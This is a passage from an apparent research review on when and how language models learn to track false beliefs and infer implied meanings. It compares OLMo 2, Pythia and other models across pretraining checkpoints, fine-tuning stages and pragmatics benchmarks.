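The paper's main text instead puts the grammar milestone at 0.05 percent of training and the belief milestone at 12.5 percent, and describes the second as taking about 25 times longer. Those percentages differ by a factor of 250, so 0.05 is most likely a slip for 0.5. The main pretraining stage of the 7B model covered 3.9 trillion tokens, and 0.5 percent of that is about 20 billion, close to the 25 billion in the paper's appendix, while 0.05 percent is only about 2 billion. With that correction, belief tracking took roughly 12 to 25 times as much text as grammar, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses.

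Even this understates the difference, because the model had to reach 80 percent on grammar but only beat 50 percent on beliefs. The 7B model finished pretraining with about 57 percent on all 192 passages, so it never learned the task by the standard that Kouwenhoven and colleagues applied to grammar.

This order fits the prediction that models first learn what most reduces their loss. It does not show that learning grammar causes a model to track beliefs. Kouwenhoven and colleagues think grammar may be necessary for tracking beliefs, but caution that more text will not automatically produce this ability.

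### Four sizes of OLMo 2 at the end of pretraining

For each condition, Kouwenhoven and colleagues report the share of correct answers on 48 passages at the last checkpoint of the main pretraining stage.

| Condition | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief, action verb | 0.250 | 0.042 | 0.542 | 0.833 |
| False belief, "thinks" | 0.292 | 0.562 | 0.938 | 0.979 |
| True belief, action verb | 0.771 | 1.000 | 0.896 | 0.750 |
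| True belief, "thinks" | 0.750 | 0.688 | 0.188 | 0.354 |

In the action-verb passages, the 7B model got all 48 right when the character held a true belief, but only 2 of 48 when the belief was false. The perfect score isn't evidence of mastery, because the model named the object's real location in 94 of the 96 passages. It completed "David goes to get the wine from the" with the place where the wine really was, almost regardless of what David had seen.

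A better measure of belief tracking is how much the character's knowledge changes the model's answer. We can compute this as the share of false belief passages in which the model names the original location minus the share of true belief passages in which it does the same. A model that ignores what the character saw scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. With an action verb, the score is 0.02 for the 1B model, 0.04 for the 7B, 0.44 for the 13B and 0.58 for the 32B. People's overall accuracy of 82.7 percent corresponds to a score of about 0.65.

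By this measure, OLMo 2 barely tracks beliefs at 7 billion parameters when the verb gives no hint. It tracks them partly at 13 billion and comes fairly close to people at 32 billion. The same calculation for "thinks" gives 0.04, 0.25, 0.13 and 0.33. The 7B model is therefore somewhat sensitive to what the character saw, but only with "thinks". The word makes the task harder for the two larger models.

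After "thinks", the 13B model named the original location in 45 of the 48 false belief passages, which is correct, but also in 39 of the 48 true belief passages, where it is wrong because David had watched Marta move the wine. As models get larger, they do better on the false belief passages and worse on the true belief ones. Young children, by contrast, find false beliefs harder. Adults find the true belief passages slightly harder, but the difference is far smaller than in the models.

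### Why "thinks" misleads the models

Kouwenhoven and colleagues trace the error to how people use "thinks". If someone tells you "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store", you may suspect that Bo did not go, because a speaker who was sure that Bo went could have said "Alex knows". Writers therefore tend to use "thinks" when a belief is doubtful or wrong, and a model can learn from many such sentences that what follows "thinks" is often false.

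This resembles inferring "not all" from "some", since in both cases the listener considers the stronger word the speaker didn't choose. The error may therefore come from something close to a pragmatic inference. The models have learned what "thinks" often implies, but they apply that implication even when the story makes clear that the character is right.

Trott and colleagues found that "thinks" also pushed human readers toward the original location, and that the size of the effect fell almost exactly in the middle of the range for the 41 models. But whether the character had seen the object move affected people more than it affected any model. The researchers infer that the statistics of language could account for people's response to "thinks" but not for the full strength of their belief tracking. A model can learn what usually goes with a word through repeated exposure, but it has to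 keep track of a whole scene to follow who saw what.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues then tested whether the contrast between "thinks" and an action verb causes the answers. They took pairs of passages that differed only in the ending, recorded the instruction-tuned 7B model's activations at the last token, and computed the difference, which they call a "think vector". They then added this vector to the model's activations, or subtracted it, as the model processed passages from other stories.

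At the most responsive layers, adding the vector to false belief passages with an action verb raised accuracy, and subtracting it lowered accuracy. In true belief passages, adding it lowered accuracy when the passage had an action verb, and subtracting it raised accuracy when the passage had "thinks". These results would be expected if the vector pushes the model toward the original location. Adding the vector to false belief passages that already contained "thinks" lowered accuracy, which fits this explanation less well. The edit may have disrupted a model that was already near its best.

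The experiment shows that this internal contrast affects the model's answers, which a linear probe could not have shown. It doesn't show that the model represents David's belief, because a vector that pushed toward "garage" regardless of what David saw would produce much the same results. Kouwenhoven and colleagues allow that some real reasoning about beliefs may exist alongside the learned pattern, which sometimes helps and sometimes hinders that reasoning.

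### A large model needs enough text, and text needs a large enough model

All four sizes of OLMo 2 were trained on trillions of tokens, so comparing them reveals little about how much text the ability requires. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) therefore compares OLMo 2 with Pythia, an older family of open models. The Pythia models range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters and were trained on about 299 billion tokens each. The OLMo 2 models in the comparison have 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters and were trained on between 3.9 and 5 trillion tokens in the main stage of pretraining.

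Pythia models of every size stayed around chance. So did the smallest OLMo 2 model, although it was trained on 4 trillion tokens. Only the 7B and 13B OLMo 2 models improved, toward the end of the main stage. Model size and amount of training text had a positive interaction in the statistical analysis, meaning that extra text helped larger models more.

Pythia and OLMo 2 also differ in training data and recipe, so comparing Pythia-12B with OLMo 2 13B doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of text. The improvement across OLMo 2's checkpoints is better evidence of that effect, because the model and training recipe stay the same. The timing is also consistent with it, since Pythia's training stops at about 300 billion tokens, around where OLMo 2 7B began to stay above chance.

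Trott and colleagues found no significant effect of the amount of training text across their 41 models, which seems to conflict with this. However, their analysis estimated a single effect for models of every size, so it could easily miss an effect that occurs only in models that are large enough.

The two checkpoint papers also report different accuracies for the 13B model on false belief passages with an action verb. Rivière and colleagues report 0.295, while Kouwenhoven and colleagues report 0.542. The lower figure is an average over all the checkpoints Rivière and colleagues examined, including early ones from before the model had learned much. They report that the final checkpoint did slightly better than chance, which agrees with 0.542. So the model was below chance for most of pretraining, because it kept naming the object's real location, and rose above 50 percent only near the end.

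A smaller mismatch remains in the 13B model's scores. Its four scores in Kouwenhoven and colleagues' table average 64 percent, but Trott and colleagues rank the 13B base model among their best performers, at around 74.5 percent. Trott and colleagues tested the released model, which had also gone through mid-training, and the two papers calculate word probabilities slightly differently. Kouwenhoven and colleagues saw no clear effect of mid-training, so the cause is uncertain. Differences of a few points between models are therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

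### The facts of a scene come before beliefs about it

To know where David will look for the wine, a reader needs to know where it was, where it went and who moved it. Rivière and colleagues checked whether the models learn such facts first. They added four endings to each of the 192 passages, which made 768 items. Two of the endings were about where the object was at the start and at the end of the story. The other two were about who had put it in its first location and who had moved it to the second.

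They focused on OLMo 2 13B, the model with the best results on beliefs. It became good at both location questions and the question about who moved the object earlier in pretraining than it did at beliefs, and its final scores on those three questions were higher. One would expect this order if a model builds belief tracking on an understanding of the scene.

The fourth question was who had put the object in its original place. Strangely, the model got this wrong throughout pretraining, favoring the character who later moved it. In the wine story, it would choose Marta instead of David as the person who put the wine in the garage. Rivière and colleagues repeated the test with more closely matched wording and found the same bias.

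They also changed the last sentence to be about Marta instead of David. Marta moved the wine herself, so she always knows it is in the fridge. After "Marta thinks", the 13B model still favored the garage, and did so more strongly when David had missed the move, as though his false belief were also hers.

A reader who inferred each character's belief from the events could not make these mistakes and still get David's false belief right, because the difference between David and Marta depends on who did what. Rivière and colleagues suggest that the model may have several overlapping sensitivities instead of one general ability to track beliefs. The confusion between David and Marta is a practical problem for a model following a conversation among several people, because what a remark means can depend on who knows what.

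In a broader study, *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found evidence that models learn skills in a stable order. Their implicit curriculum hypothesis also holds that models learn compound skills after the simpler ones they consist of. They wrote 91 tasks, including copying a string, forming a plural, translating a word and solving arithmetic problems. Some tasks combined others, such as turning "run" into "running" and then writing it in capitals. They tracked models from OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Pythia and LLM360 over as much as the first trillion tokens of training and recorded when each model first reached a fixed accuracy on each task.

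Models learned the tasks in a similar order. Copying and simple pronoun resolution came early, followed by changes of case, word forms and translation, then harder and compound tasks. The rank correlation between two models' orders, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, averaged 0.81 across the 45 pairs of models and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. A compound task appeared no earlier than its parts in 54 of 76 cases, and before at least one of them in the other 22.

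The agreement also depends on how one defines learning. If a task counts as learned when a model reaches a set fraction of its own best score, the average correlation drops to about 0.5. Liu and colleagues point out that a weak model can reach that threshold early without ever becoming good at the task.

None of the 91 tasks tests beliefs or implied meaning. Some resemble the scene questions, such as "Who received the apples?" after a sentence about Alice giving apples to Bob, and the models tended to learn these before most of the compound tasks. If the pattern extends to intent, models should learn to resolve pronouns and extract facts before they learn to infer what a speaker intends. This extrapolates from word and number tasks, although the results from OLMo 2 13B also suggest this order.

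### What post-training changes

Post-training might improve a model's grasp of other people's perspectives, since it teaches the model to respond to what users want. Max van Duijn and colleagues suggested this in 2023, comparing post-training to the way people reward cooperative partners and shun uncooperative ones. Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested the idea on 17 open models, many of which come in base, instruction-tuned and reasoning versions. Reasoning versions are trained further to work through a problem before they answer.

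Both kinds of post-training improved overall accuracy. For a model of average size, instruction tuning multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.4. Instruction tuning also weakened the misleading effect of "thinks", while reasoning training strengthened it. The test measures only a model's immediate prediction, as the probability of the next word in the story, and gives it no chance to reason first. The result therefore does not show that reasoning models understand beliefs less well in ordinary use.

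Instruction tuning and preference optimization somewhat improved the smaller OLMo 2 models' performance on false beliefs but changed the 32B model's little. On true beliefs, post-training mostly had no effect, but the 32B model got noticeably worse. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suspect that a model this large has learned the usual plot of false belief stories, in which the character turns out to be wrong, and follows it even when the details differ. The 1B model, which had never learned the task in pretraining, also lost accuracy on true belief passages with an action verb. A later section considers what happens when developers train models that are not yet capable of a skill.

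Rivière and colleagues examined the 13B model stage by stage. Its accuracy on passages with "thinks" hardly changed after pretraining. The clearest gain came in false belief passages that use an action verb instead of "thinks", so the model has to rely on what the character saw. Kouwenhoven and colleagues report that the 13B model's true belief scores changed little, so it did not improve simply by naming the original location more often.

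The model had some of this ability before the gain from post-training, since its answers to these passages already depended on what the character had seen. However, Trott and colleagues found no significant overall difference between base and instruction-tuned models after accounting for size. Post-training seems to help certain models in certain conditions, and an average over many models can hide this.

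### Is there a sudden jump?

Some of these changes look sudden. On 48 false belief passages with an action verb, the 7B OLMo 2 model answers 2 correctly and the 13B model answers 26. Rivière and colleagues also report that near the end of the 13B model's main pretraining stage, its accuracy suddenly rose on false belief passages with an action verb and, at the same time, dropped on true belief passages with "thinks".

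*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes a long-running dispute over whether sudden improvements are real or come from the way researchers measure them. Accuracy on the false belief test can jump even when the model's probabilities change gradually. For example, the log-odds of the correct answer on one passage might climb steadily from −1 to 1 during training. The answer counts as wrong until the log-odds cross zero, and right afterward. If many passages cross zero at about the same time, accuracy rises sharply.

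That cannot fully explain the late change in the 13B model, because Rivière and colleagues also see sudden shifts in the log-odds. But a gradual change can look sudden when checkpoints are far apart, and they spaced theirs logarithmically, so the gaps are widest at the end of training. Kouwenhoven and colleagues spaced their checkpoints evenly, but with only 50 over 5 trillion tokens, each is still about 100 billion tokens from the next. That is four times as much text as the 7B model needed to learn most of the grammar in BLiMP.

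Both parts of the late change moved the model toward naming the original location, which is right for false belief passages but wrong for true belief passages, so the change was not simply an improvement. With an action verb, accuracy on true belief passages was still high at the end (0.896), so the model did become more sensitive to what the character had seen. With "thinks", it mainly became more biased toward the original location. In a complete sweep of the 7B model's checkpoints, scores rose and fell from one checkpoint to the next. There are only 12 underlying stories, so changed answers on two or three of them can move a score considerably.

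The apparent jump between sizes may also come from random variation between training runs. Two runs with the same design can end differently because of their random starting values and the order of their data. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) finds that, on some tasks, many runs of the same kind of model divide into clear successes and clear failures. As models grow, the share of successful runs rises gradually, and the performance of those runs mostly does too. However, the most common outcome changes abruptly from failure to success. A researcher who trains one model at each size will usually see the most common outcome, and therefore a jump.

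The OLMo 2 studies have only one pretraining run at each size, so the 7B model's failure and the 13B model's success may each be due to chance. The evidence suggests that belief tracking appears late and unevenly in larger models, but it does not establish a particular threshold between 7 and 13 billion parameters. Repeated runs with different random seeds could settle whether such a threshold exists. Researchers released 45 additional Pythia runs in 2025, but the Pythia models never succeeded on this test.

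## Is the ability present before fine-tuning, or does fine-tuning create it?

Two studies of implicature disagree about whether the ability is present before fine-tuning. In 2022, Ruis and colleagues found that base models did only slightly better than guessing, while many instruction-tuned models did much better. They concluded that pretraining had not yet produced pragmatic understanding on its own. In 2025, Yu and colleagues repeated the test with newer base models, the best of which answered 76 percent of the items correctly, and concluded that much of the ability comes from pretraining.

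Both results can be correct, because developers changed how they train base models in the years between the two. Some developers now include instructions and answers in the last part of pretraining. A good score from a recent base model therefore shows that the model had the ability before fine-tuning, but not that it learned the ability from ordinary text.

### The 2022 test

The test uses dialogues that Elizabeth Jasmi George and Radhika Mamidi published in 2020, in which someone answers a question indirectly. In 718 of them, the answer implies yes or no. Ruis and colleagues tested models on 600 and kept the other 118 as examples to put in prompts. As in the example of Esther and Juan, a model had to rank the right ending above the wrong one. Each dialogue appeared in six wordings. Five people also answered each item and were right 86.2 percent of the time on average.

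The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the models, first with no examples in the prompt and then with five solved ones.

| Model | Fine-tuning | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B | None | 57.7 | 68.7 |
| BLOOM 176B | None | 54.2 | 65.4 |
| OPT 13B | None | 61.0 | 67.4 |
| Cohere 52B | None | 58.5 | 65.1 |
| BlenderBot 2.7B | Conversations | 53.4 | 53.3 |
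| Flan-T5 11B | One instruction per dataset | 60.8 | 61.7 |
| Cohere-command 52B | New instruction for each example | 60.2 | 75.4 |
| text-davinci-001 (OpenAI) | New instruction for each example | 72.3 | 74.5 |
| text-davinci-003 (OpenAI) | New instruction for each example | 71.2 | 79.7 |
| GPT-4 | New instruction for each example | 81.8 | 82.0 |

Without examples in the prompt, the base models scored between 51 and 61 percent. Fine-tuning on conversations or with one instruction per dataset made little difference. Models fine-tuned with a new instruction for each example scored between 70 and 82 percent, apart from Cohere-command. Ruis and colleagues suspected that the variety of instructions explained the improvement.

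However, five examples in the prompt raised GPT-3's score by 11 points without changing the model. Ruis and colleagues thought it unlikely that a model could learn to understand implicature from so few examples, and proposed that the examples mainly show what form the answer should take. To check this, they gave Cohere-command and text-davinci-001 examples with random answers, and the scores did not fall. They ran this check only on tuned models, so applying the result to GPT-3 assumes that it would respond the same way.

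Unfamiliarity with the format could hide an ability. Suppose a model has a baseline bias, whatever the dialogue, that makes "yes" four times as likely as "no" after "which means". Juan's reply might cut those odds from 4 to 4/3, but the model would still choose "yes" because the odds are above 1. It would get the item wrong even though the reply had shifted its odds in the right direction. Examples in the prompt could correct the bias toward "yes" without teaching the model anything about implicature.

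Cohere-command, a fine-tuned version of Cohere's 52B base model, led the base model by only 1.7 points without examples but by 10.3 points with five. If fine-tuning had only taught the format, this lead should have shrunk once both models saw examples. The widening lead is the best evidence in the study that fine-tuning added something beyond the format. But it comes from one pair of models whose training data outsiders cannot inspect, and the fine-tuning may instead have made the model better at learning from examples.

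Ruis and colleagues also estimated how large a model would have to be to match people. They extended a straight line through the scores of the two largest models in each family, which gave 642 billion parameters for GPT-3 and 125 billion for Cohere-command. The GPT-3 estimate assumes that developers would keep training base models in the same way, but they did not.

### Newer base models on the same test

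When Yu and colleagues ran the test without examples, the 7B, 13B and 32B base versions of OLMo 2 scored 71.7, 70.5 and 75.5 percent. Alibaba's Qwen3 base models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters scored 63.8, 67.3 and 69.5 percent. With 600 items, a score near 70 percent has a margin of error of almost 4 points, so the 1.2-point drop from OLMo 2 7B to 13B could easily be due to chance.

Model size cannot explain the improvement since 2022. OLMo 2 13B scored 9.5 points higher than OPT 13B, and OLMo 2 7B beat GPT-3 by 14 points with one twenty-fifth of the parameters. But the lead over GPT-3 falls to 3 points if GPT-3 gets five examples and OLMo 2 gets none. Much of the difference between the old and new base models may therefore be that the new ones can infer what kind of answer the text calls for without examples.

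Yu and colleagues credit the amount and quality of the pretraining data. This is plausible because OLMo 2 7B learned from about 4 trillion tokens of carefully filtered text, and its developers' choices about that text could improve both the model's common sense and its familiarity with questions. Alternatively, the models may have learned from instructions during mid-training, or their training data may have included the test itself.

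The dialogues have been on the web since 2020, and Ruis and colleagues published their version on GitHub and Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on OLMo 2, describes removing test items from the instruction data used in mid-training by deleting any document in which at least 10 percent of the word sequences also occurred in one of the team's evaluation tasks. The main tasks test knowledge, reading, common sense and math, so this step would not necessarily have caught the implicature dialogues.

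Memorization seems unlikely to account for most of the improvement, though. A model that had memorized the answers should score far above 76 percent, and most of the tuned models tested on the same dialogues in 2026 did no better than OLMo 2. Some of the dialogues may also have appeared in training as ordinary scripts, without a label for whether the answer meant yes or no. OLMo 2's data are public, so a search could show how many of the 600 items they contain, as one did for the false belief passages.

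### Instructions in the pretraining data

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* reports that the pool of text selected for OLMo 2's mid-training included 17 billion tokens from FLAN, a large collection of language tasks rewritten as instructions with answers, and 1.26 billion tokens of questions and answers from Stack Exchange, a network of forums. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for finding out whether a model has seen a given text, lists the Stack Exchange text as about 2.5 percent of the 50 billion tokens in the smallest final mixture. The larger mixtures repeated it two or four times.

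The team also used an automatic quality filter to choose web pages for mid-training. The filter's examples of good text came from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply and from a collection of instructions with model-written answers, so even the ordinary web pages in this stage resembled helpful explanations.

Mid-training greatly improved some of OLMo 2 7B's skills and barely changed others. Its score rose from 24.1 to 67.5 percent on grade-school math problems and from 40.7 to 60.8 on DROP, a reading test. On WinoGrande, which requires common sense to work out what a word such as "it" refers to, its score rose only from 75.8 to 77.2. Understanding that Juan's work keeps him from the party has more in common with WinoGrande than with arithmetic, so mid-training may have contributed little to that part of the task, although it could still have taught the model to expect an answer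 after a question.

A smaller trial supports the same conclusion. The team compared a mid-training mixture in which FLAN made up about 9 percent of the text with one that had no FLAN but more text from Stack Exchange. The mixture with FLAN scored slightly lower on a group of general multiple-choice tasks (74.2 versus 75.2) but much higher on a sample of math problems (46.0 versus 28.5). The mixtures differed in other ways too, and neither trial measured implicature.

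Researchers could separate the contributions of main pretraining and mid-training directly by giving the yes-or-no test to OLMo 2's public checkpoints from the end of each stage. Kouwenhoven and colleagues made this comparison for belief tracking and saw no clear effect of mid-training, but implicature could be different.

The line between pretraining and fine-tuning is even less clear in later models. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on the next generation of these models, describes a mid-training mixture of 100 billion tokens. About 1.1 percent of it comes from the instruction-tuning data of Tülu 3, an earlier project on post-training, and 5 percent comes from FLAN. Another 8 percent or so is worked-out reasoning, much of it written by other language models. The team included this data to prepare the model for post-training.

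The main stage of Olmo 3's pretraining also favors similar text. The team trained another quality filter on examples that included conversations with chatbots, then repeated the highest-scoring web pages up to seven times. Comparing the Olmo 3 base model with its instruction-tuned version therefore measures the effect of additional instruction tuning. It doesn't show how a model that had never learned from instructions would behave, though many people would assume it does from the term "base model".

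### Explaining why someone chose a reply

Yu and colleagues considered the yes-or-no test too simple, so they built AltPrag, the test in which models explain replies such as the two about going to the gym. They took scenarios from two existing benchmarks and had GPT-4o write three replies to the opening line of each, along with the intention behind each reply. The replies had to be similar in meaning but different in effect, and at least two of the three had to break one of Grice's maxims. Pairing the replies produced 1,298 items, which three of the researchers checked. They kept the 650 that all three approved, then added a copy of each with the replies in reverse order, for a total of 1,300.

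Of the 22 models, 18 are the base, SFT and DPO versions of six models: three sizes of OLMo 2, the related OLMoE, and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. The other four are Qwen3 base models. On the ten-point scale, base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged about 6, while the DPO versions generally scored 8 or more. Yu and colleagues report a statistically significant rise at every step from base to SFT and from SFT to DPO.

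GPT-4.1 also compared the explanations in pairs. The table shows how often, in percent, it preferred the version from the later stage.

| Model | SFT over base | DPO over SFT | DPO over base |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1 | 80.2 | 89.2 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 72.4 | 76.9 | 90.1 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 43.2 | 92.3 | 85.8 |
| OLMoE | 67.6 | 55.3 | 80.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.7 | 68.0 | 83.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61.3 | 90.4 | 89.0 |

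In one case, GPT-4.1 chose the base version of OLMo 2 32B over the SFT version, by 56.7 to 43.2 percent. If the comparison covered all 650 original items, chance alone would rarely produce such a margin. Yu and colleagues write that the order of the stages holds at every size, but this result is an exception. It also seems inconsistent with the significant rise they report for the same model on the ten-point scale.

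The base version of Llama 3.1 70B also lost to its SFT version, but by a smaller margin than the 8B base version did. SFT may have less to add to large base models because they already explain intentions well, or the SFT data may have taught the 32B model to write less detailed answers. One training run per model is not enough to tell these possibilities apart. Preference optimization after SFT produced explanations that GPT-4.1 preferred to those from both earlier versions.

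Larger models did better on AltPrag. Llama 3.1 70B beat the 8B version in 66 percent of comparisons, although both were trained on the same corpus. Yu and colleagues also argue that more pretraining text helps, because the 1.7B Qwen3 base model, trained on 36 trillion tokens, averaged 6.48, while OLMo 2 7B averaged 6.13. On the yes-or-no test, however, OLMo 2 7B scored 4.4 points higher than the same Qwen3 model. The two families also differ in the content of their training text, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the amount of text.

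### Better inference or better writing?

Some base models misread intentions on AltPrag. In one item, Callie turns up two hours late to a dinner party and Jason says he is glad she could fit them into her busy schedule. She replies, "Well, it's a good thing I'm fashionably late, right?" The base version of OLMo 2 7B explained her reply as an expression of gratitude. GPT-4.1 gave this explanation 5 out of 10 because it recognized the humor but missed that Callie was joking to get out of an awkward situation.

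In other cases, fine-tuning may have changed only how much the model writes. In an item about skydiving, a nervous student jokes that his parachute won't open, and the instructor says, "Don't worry, we've double-checked it. You're in safe hands." The SFT and DPO versions of Llama 3.1 8B both correctly identified that the instructor wants to reassure him. The DPO version added that the reply sounds professional and discussed the alternative reply. GPT-4.1 preferred the DPO version's explanation because the reference explanation also mentions a professional tone.

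A third item, about moving a ladder, contains a bit of each. A house painter asks his brother to move it, and one of the two possible replies is "Didn't realize it was in your way. I'll move it now." The base version of OLMo 2 7B wrongly wrote that this was not necessarily an offer to move the ladder. The SFT version didn't make this mistake, but only because it didn't discuss that reply. Only the DPO version interpreted both replies correctly.

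The grading could favor tuned models in several ways. GPT-4.1, the judge, comes from the same company as GPT-4o, which wrote the reference explanations. Preference optimization trains a model to write answers that judges rate highly, and GPT-4.1 may rate the same kinds of answers highly. Yu and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to consider only the content, and two trained annotators also judged 50 pairs from each comparison. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, their agreement with GPT-4.1 was 0.73 for SFT against DPO but only 0.56 for base against SFT, the comparison that matters most here. Agreement with the annotators also does not rule out a bias toward polished writing, because people can have that bias too.

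A reference answer can also miss part of an exchange's meaning. In one item, a teacher tells the principal that a new student who did poorly on her entrance exam is "really sharp", which sounds sarcastic. The principal replies that she will fit right in with some guidance. GPT-4o's reference answer interprets the reply as optimism about the student's potential and does not mention sarcasm. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B gave the same interpretation and received 10 out of 10. The question was about the reply, not the teacher's remark, but a model that had taken the remark literally could have earned the same score.

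Other choices helped the base models. GPT-4.1 could mark nonsensical answers as invalid, and the average scores exclude those answers. Base models produce them more often, so an average of 6 describes how well they explain intentions when their answers are coherent.

The prompt also helped the base models. Yu and colleagues call their method zero-shot because the prompt contains no solved AltPrag items, but they used URIAL, a template that Bill Yuchen Lin and colleagues designed in 2023 to make base models behave like assistants. It begins with a description of a helpful assistant and includes sample questions with the assistant's replies. These examples show how an assistant writes, but not how to explain an implied meaning.

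The two tests are hard to reconcile with the idea that fine-tuning creates the ability. Base models can choose the right meaning of an indirect answer well above chance, and with a suitable prompt, they can often explain why someone said it. The next section covers the theory that fine-tuning mostly brings out an ability the model already has. How much fine-tuning itself adds is less certain. The Cohere pair suggests that it can add a lot, but on AltPrag some unknown part of the gain is better writing. Yu and colleagues also point out that all the models they followed across stages came from one organization, the Allen Institute for AI, so another organization's fine-tuning might have a different effect. Probes of a base model's activations, which a later section covers, avoid the problem of writing style.

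### Some kinds of implied meaning are harder than others

A single score for pragmatic competence can hide large differences. In *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models*, Hu, Floyd and colleagues (2022) compared models with 374 people on seven tasks of 20 to 40 items each. In one item, Nate is about to leave the house when his wife points at a full bag of garbage and asks, "Are you going out?" The model must choose among four interpretations of her question. The correct one is that she wants him to take out the garbage, and the literal one is that she wants to know his plans. The other two only share words or associations with the story.

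The largest models did better than chance on nearly every task and came close to people on some. They struggled most with humor, irony and remarks that break a conversational maxim, such as "The latte is unbelievable here" in reply to a question about a man. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 chose the right punchline for a joke only 55 percent of the time. Hu and colleagues suggest that these tasks are hard because the speaker does something the listener does not expect. When the larger models were wrong, they usually chose the literal meaning, which still requires understanding the words.

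Three of the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and none of them beat chance, although two had been instruction-tuned. Fine-tuning evidently did not give the ability to models that small. But the only model without fine-tuning was a GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, so the study cannot show how large base models would have done. Hu and colleagues say they did not design the study to separate the effects of different kinds of training.

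Their results also conflict with part of Ruis and colleagues' explanation. Even the 3B version of Flan-T5, whose developers used one instruction per dataset, was among the best models on the seven tasks, but the 11B version got only 60.8 percent on the yes-or-no test. The seven tasks used numbered multiple-choice options, which probably appeared often in the roughly 1,800 tasks used to fine-tune Flan-T5. A model's score thus depends heavily on whether the test resembles its fine-tuning tasks, so a low score on one format is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

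A high score can also be misleading. When Hu and colleagues shuffled the words of the stories, the best models still did reasonably well on most tasks other than metaphor. They may have relied on individual words in the story, such as "garbage", instead of following what happened.

### How tuned models do now

Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, reused both sets of materials to test eight instruction-tuned models in English and Chinese. One part of their benchmark contains the 718 yes-or-no dialogues from which the 2022 test drew its 600. In English, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash got 85.8 percent right, about the same as the people in the 2022 test. The other seven models scored between 62.6 and 75.1 percent, no better than the OLMo 2 base models.

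Fine-tuning may still help. Cao and colleagues had the models write their answers, which is harder than ranking two endings, and switched off or minimized built-in reasoning in the models that have it. Qwen3 4B comes closest to a matched comparison. Its base version scored 69.5 percent in the test by Yu and colleagues, and a later instruction-tuned version scored 75.1 percent in the test by Cao and colleagues, despite the harder format. Asking the eight models to reason step by step before answering raised their scores on these dialogues by an average of 4.5 points across the two languages.

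Another part of the benchmark uses the items from the seven-task study. A third part uses longer exchanges from television comedies, *The Big Bang Theory* in English and *My Own Swordsman* in Chinese. The table gives the English scores, in percent, for the three tasks that were hardest in 2022. Ten native speakers provided the human scores.

| Task | Short stories, average of eight models | TV dialogue, average of eight models | TV dialogue, Gemini 3.5 Flash | TV dialogue, people |
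|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humor | 61.3 | 41.7 | 78.3 | 66.0 |
| Irony | 65.7 | 54.4 | 95.0 | 85.0 |
| Maxims | 68.3 | 52.7 | 86.7 | 79.0 |

Every model did worse on the television dialogue than on the short stories. The stories had been public for longer, so memorization could explain part of the difference. But scripts of *The Big Bang Theory* are also online, and humor was the hardest task even though the correct answers were the original punchlines. Cao and colleagues think longer exchanges require a model to combine information from several turns and notice more social cues. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored higher than the native speakers on all three tasks, so not every language model has this difficulty.

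Literal readings were still the most common mistake, and they made up a larger share of the models' errors than of people's. The difference was greatest for irony in Chinese, where about 76 percent of the models' errors were literal, compared with 15 percent of people's. Prompting the models to think about the speaker's mental state reduced the share of literal errors. On the short stories, though, the remaining errors shifted toward other wrong interpretations, which suggests that a model can reject the literal reading without identifying what the speaker means.

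Leading commercial models also fill gaps in instructions well. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) tested GPT, Claude and Gemini models on instructions that left out a detail. When the speaker relied on context to supply the detail, GPT chose the interpretation that the context suggested in 98 percent of cases, Claude in 92 percent and Gemini in 89 percent, without any examples. A second speaker often did not mean what the context suggested. After feedback about this, GPT chose the contextual interpretation in 79 percent of cases and Gemini in 70 percent, while Claude stayed at 92 percent. People vary in a similar way. Some keep choosing the contextual interpretation with less confidence, and others begin to choose at random.

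Strong models can still answer more literally than people do. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 models with 313 people on sentences with "if" in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. In one item, Mary had said, "If Paul mows the lawn, he will get 50€," nobody has mowed the lawn, and the question is whether Paul got the money. Strictly, Mary didn't say what happens if Paul doesn't mow the lawn, but people usually infer that he gets nothing, and they answered no in more than 88 percent of such cases.

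Other sentences call for a different inference. If Mary says, "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven", the pizza is presumably there whether or not John is hungry. When people were told that John wasn't hungry, they said there was pizza in 57 percent of cases. Since so many disagreed, a model that gives the other answer isn't clearly wrong.

Most models applied one rule to both kinds of sentence. Twelve, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, followed strict logic and generally drew neither inference. Eight others read "if" as "only if" in both kinds, which gives the expected answer about the lawn but the wrong one about the pizza. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, gave the expected answer 97 percent of the time for sentences like the lawn one and 17 percent for sentences like the pizza one. Morosi and colleagues found no reliable difference between open and closed models, or between models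 with and without reasoning training.

The scoring may make the first group look worse than it is. Morosi and colleagues sorted the models' answers into only true and false, whereas people's answers could also be "undetermined". A model that correctly infers what Mary implied might still answer that her words don't settle the question, particularly when the prompt asks what is true "based on what Mary says". Almost all of the models were tuned, so the study doesn't show whether their fixed rules come from pretraining or fine-tuning. OLMo 2 32B would be a good model to test this on, because its instruction-tuned version treated every "if" as "only if" and anyone can run the same items on its base version.

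## What does instruction tuning reuse from the pretrained model?

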